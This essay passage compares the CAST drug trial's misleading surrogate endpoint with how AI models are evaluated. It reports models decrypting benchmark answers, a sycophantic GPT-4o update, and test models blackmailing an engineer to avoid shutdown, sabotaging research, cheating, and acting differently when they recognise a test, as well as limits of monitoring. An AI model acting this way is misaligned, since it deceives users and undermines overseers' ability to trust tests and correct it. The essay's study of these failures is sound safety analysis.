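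The main trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), began in 1987 with three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. Before assigning anyone to a group, doctors gave every patient a drug and used a portable heart recorder to check whether it worked. By the end of March 1989, they had tested 2,309 patients this way, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75 per cent, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only those 1,727 entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo.

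In the main comparison, only patients who had already responded well to a drug received one, so they should have benefited if suppressing the beats saved lives.

Instead, more of them died. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The death rate was 2.5 times as high with the drugs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch gives the totals from the final analysis as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The causes were as follows:

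| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, yet irregular heartbeats caused most of the additional deaths. Prentice's condition failed, because if the drugs had affected survival only through the extra beats, patients could have done worse only if those beats had protected them.

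As with pink disease, the harm was too rare for an individual doctor to notice. A doctor with thirty such patients on the drugs would have lost two or three in ten months instead of one. Every patient had recently had a heart attack, so no single death would have been surprising, and the heart recordings would have looked better than before. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and review, adds that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply were about equally common in both groups, but were more often fatal in patients on the drugs. A doctor who watched for non-fatal warning signs would therefore have seen little difference.

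The trial continued as CAST-II with moricizine, the remaining drug. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the rules to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. They stopped CAST-II early too, because more patients died on moricizine than on placebo.

Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning from mechanisms. But according to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, the philosopher Bennett Holman considers the episode an example of massive bias by the drugs' sponsors, and therefore a poor test of mechanistic reasoning. Flecainide's history gives Holman some support. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, especially in patients with heart disease, so doctors had evidence about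 a dangerous mechanism as well as a helpful one. But they could not have worked out from the mechanisms alone which effect was larger, so they had to count deaths.

Doctors can also read too much into a failed surrogate. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended CAST's result to many heart conditions the trial had not covered, such as thickened heart muscle. CAST enrolled only patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and its first report left open whether the result applied to anyone else.

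### Where deep learning relies on signs

For many tasks, a test of a model measures something very close to the outcome. If a company wants software that sorts invoices, and a model's program sorts a thousand new ones correctly, the company has most of what it wanted. An engineer who compares two training methods on such tasks is like a doctor who judges treatments by counting deaths rather than heartbeats.

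A correct answer can be a poor sign of ability. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. These correct answers did not show that the model could find obscure information. Researchers can discover this by reading what the model did.

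It is harder to tell whether a model is honest or safe, or whether a year of conversations with it leaves a person better off. Developers can't observe every situation in which a model might deceive someone, or wait a year before each release, so they rely on signs such as users' ratings and the model's behaviour in invented dilemmas.

Training also optimizes a measured sign more heavily than medicine usually does. Flecainide had unintended effects on the heart, but making more heart recordings did not change the drug. In reinforcement learning, the training program repeatedly changes the model to raise its reward. If the reward depends partly on something other than the outcome, training can increase that part instead. Suppose users' ratings rise by one point for each point of usefulness and one for each point of flattery. An update that makes answers one point less useful and three points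 more flattering then raises the ratings by two points.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

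OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version passed the company's checks. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI then ran the combined model on its standard sets of questions, including some about behaviour, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old version. Those given the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each new model before release, were less happy. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off and some worried about its tone, but they did not explicitly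 identify sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for it.

The company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model. Over the following weekend, it watched how people used the model and read their feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

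The A/B test was a controlled comparison, and its result was probably accurate, since users may well have preferred the new model. But it measured whether they liked the answers, and OpenAI needed to know whether the answers were good for them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, says the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's A/B tests also used thumbs-up ratings, so the company had trained the model partly on the same kind of sign it then used to check the model, and the check was unlikely to reveal a flaw in that sign.

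OpenAI was less certain about the cause than about the checks. It thought the new thumbs-up reward had weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy under control, but it called this an early assessment and said the other changes might have contributed. OpenAI could test this explanation by training the same model without the thumbs-up reward and seeing whether the sycophancy disappeared, but it did not report such an ablation.

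OpenAI also gave no figures for how many people the update had harmed, so this case has nothing comparable to the count of deaths that made CAST conclusive. The flattery was obvious enough for people to recognise by reading the answers, but a milder change in the same direction could have lasted much longer.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. The result of a sycophancy test is still only a sign, but it is closer to the outcome than a count of thumbs-up ratings.

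### Training a model to pass a safety test

*Alignment training* is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Developers usually judge it by tests, so they need to know whether better test results mean better behaviour outside the tests.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a set of fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, tried to blackmail the engineer. Other dilemmas gave the agent a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

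Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests on average. The researchers first trained it on about ten thousand similar dilemmas in which an AI resisted the temptation. They then rewrote this data so that the AI also discussed its values and reasons. Finally, they tried conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
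|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on the test. The team also ran an automated audit that covered a much wider range of misbehaviour and did not resemble the training data. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit. The model trained on giving advice did best in the audit's overall category of misaligned behaviour, although it had seen less than a twentieth as much text as the model trained on 85 million tokens.

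Leaked test questions can't explain these results, because Anthropic had finished the models' original training before it published the dilemmas. The training on similar dilemmas seems to have taught the model how to behave in that kind of story and little else. Anthropic had used such data for the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

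Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. If training on similar cases raises the pass rates to 99 and 90 per cent, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so it provides almost no evidence of safety even though the scores have improved.

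The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude produced the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour on the tests rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent, almost as high as without the training. In other experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution training also lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of these methods work.

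Improvements from training against a test sometimes carry over beyond it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improved a model's scores on public safety benchmarks for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced these problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. One possible reason is that each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general ability, so it had less to gain from a trick that worked on only one.

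At the end of 2026, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but it comes from someone who studies the models' internals. Kutasov and Chen show that some training does carry over, but neither they nor Lindsey offer a way to know in advance which training will.

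### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also a poor guide to a model's behaviour in real use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A blood test is similarly misleading when patients take their pills only in the week before a check-up.

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that examined the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, it picked out the test more than 70 per cent of the time in every model, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

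This does not prove that the models act on the difference, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test did not significantly change its results. Also telling it what the test measured changed them substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or wrong. What the agent was told about the test's purpose therefore seems to have mattered more than being told that it was in a test.

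A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 found the opposite bias. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports that the model cheated on one task 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The rates for the previous version, Fable 5.1, were 57 and 53 per cent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

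Tests made OpenAI's models look less safe than they were and Fable 5.2 look safer, so no single correction, such as demanding better scores, would work for both. Developers would have to measure the gap separately for each model, and probably for each kind of test.

Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating an audit as a test. They found that this had apparently shaped a choice in 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems fair, because a reader can't work out how to adjust the results from the frequency alone.

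*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. It also describes a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outsiders can't do this without access to the model's internals, and the method may not work on a model that developed the habit by itself.

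### Audits, staged release and monitoring

A defender of current practice can reply that developers don't have to trust any single sign. They can audit a model in situations unlike its training, release it to a few users first, and monitor it afterwards. Together, these checks might provide the comparison that bloodletting lacked.

Some good evidence supports the reply. A separate audit exposed a weakness in training on similar dilemmas that the test scores had not shown. Monitoring caught the sycophantic GPT-4o within days. OpenAI could then restore the old model for everyone at once, whereas doctors who stopped prescribing a drug could not undo the doses their patients had already taken.

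A staged release can resemble a randomised trial if chance decides who gets the new model, but the developer still has to measure the right outcome. OpenAI's A/B test had a proper comparison group but did not detect the problem, because thumbs-up ratings and patterns of use could not reveal it.

Rare harms are hard to detect even with the right measure. Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 users have a mental health crisis in a given month whatever model they use, and that an update adds one more. By the rule of thumb used for CAST, with *p* at about 0.002 and *d* at 0.0001, a developer would need more than three million users in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. If 500 million people used the updated model, though, it would cause 50,000 more crises a month. The largest companies have enough users for such a test, but they would need to know who had a crisis, and most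 people don't report one to the maker of their chatbot.

Monitoring is also limited to what people or programs can see. Lindsey expects problems to become harder to catch by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to monitor internal activity directly. But a reading of internal activity is another sign that researchers would have to check against behaviour in real use.

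Audits share this limitation. Kutasov and colleagues concede that their audits cover a finite set of failures and cannot rule out that a model would take catastrophic action in an untested situation. If several audits rely on the same kinds of invented situations, they may all miss the same problem, just as ten doctors could all credit a treatment when their patients would have recovered anyway.

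Slow harms are the hardest to catch with a staged release. If a chatbot gradually makes people more dependent or worse at judging advice, a two-week test will show little, and once everyone has the new model, no comparison group is left. To detect such harms, a company would have to keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for months and measure how people's lives were going in both groups, as well as how they rated the answers.
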